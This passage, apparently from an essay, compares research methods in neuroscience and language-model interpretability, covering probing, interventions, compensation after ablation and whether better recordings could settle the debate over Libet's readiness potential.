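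The warning about averaging backwards from an action mostly does not apply to a probe at the colon, since researchers can include every prompt, whichever answer follows. But they can still select on the outcome in other ways. In their artificial task, Han and colleagues analysed only responses that ended in the correct answer, and the final answer might be easier or harder to read in the responses they excluded.

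An intervention can push a brain or a neural network out of its normal state. In a network, researchers can compare the altered activations with those on ordinary inputs, although a crude comparison will miss some faulty interventions. They can also restore the network exactly by removing the change. In a brain, an electric current spreads through tissue that researchers don't fully record, and the birds in Otchy and colleagues' study needed days to sing normally again after a lesion.

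Brains and language models can both compensate for a loss, so the lesson about backups applies fully to both. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a motor-planning area in mice, where neurons in both hemispheres predict the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its normal pattern of activity soon returned, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. This suggests that each side can restore the other. Language models also partly repair the effects of an ablation, by an amount that varies between inputs.

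Research on networks also gives neuroscientists a reason to doubt that better recordings will settle the dispute about the RP. Emneby and colleagues had complete, noise-free recordings of their small network's activations on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Changing the activations along the direction that best predicted the target still had almost no effect on the output. A perfect recording of every neuron during Libet's task might predict movements far better than the EEG does. But to find out whether the activity behind the RP helps produce those movements, researchers would still have to change that activity, find something that varies it at random, or learn how the neurons that receive it respond.
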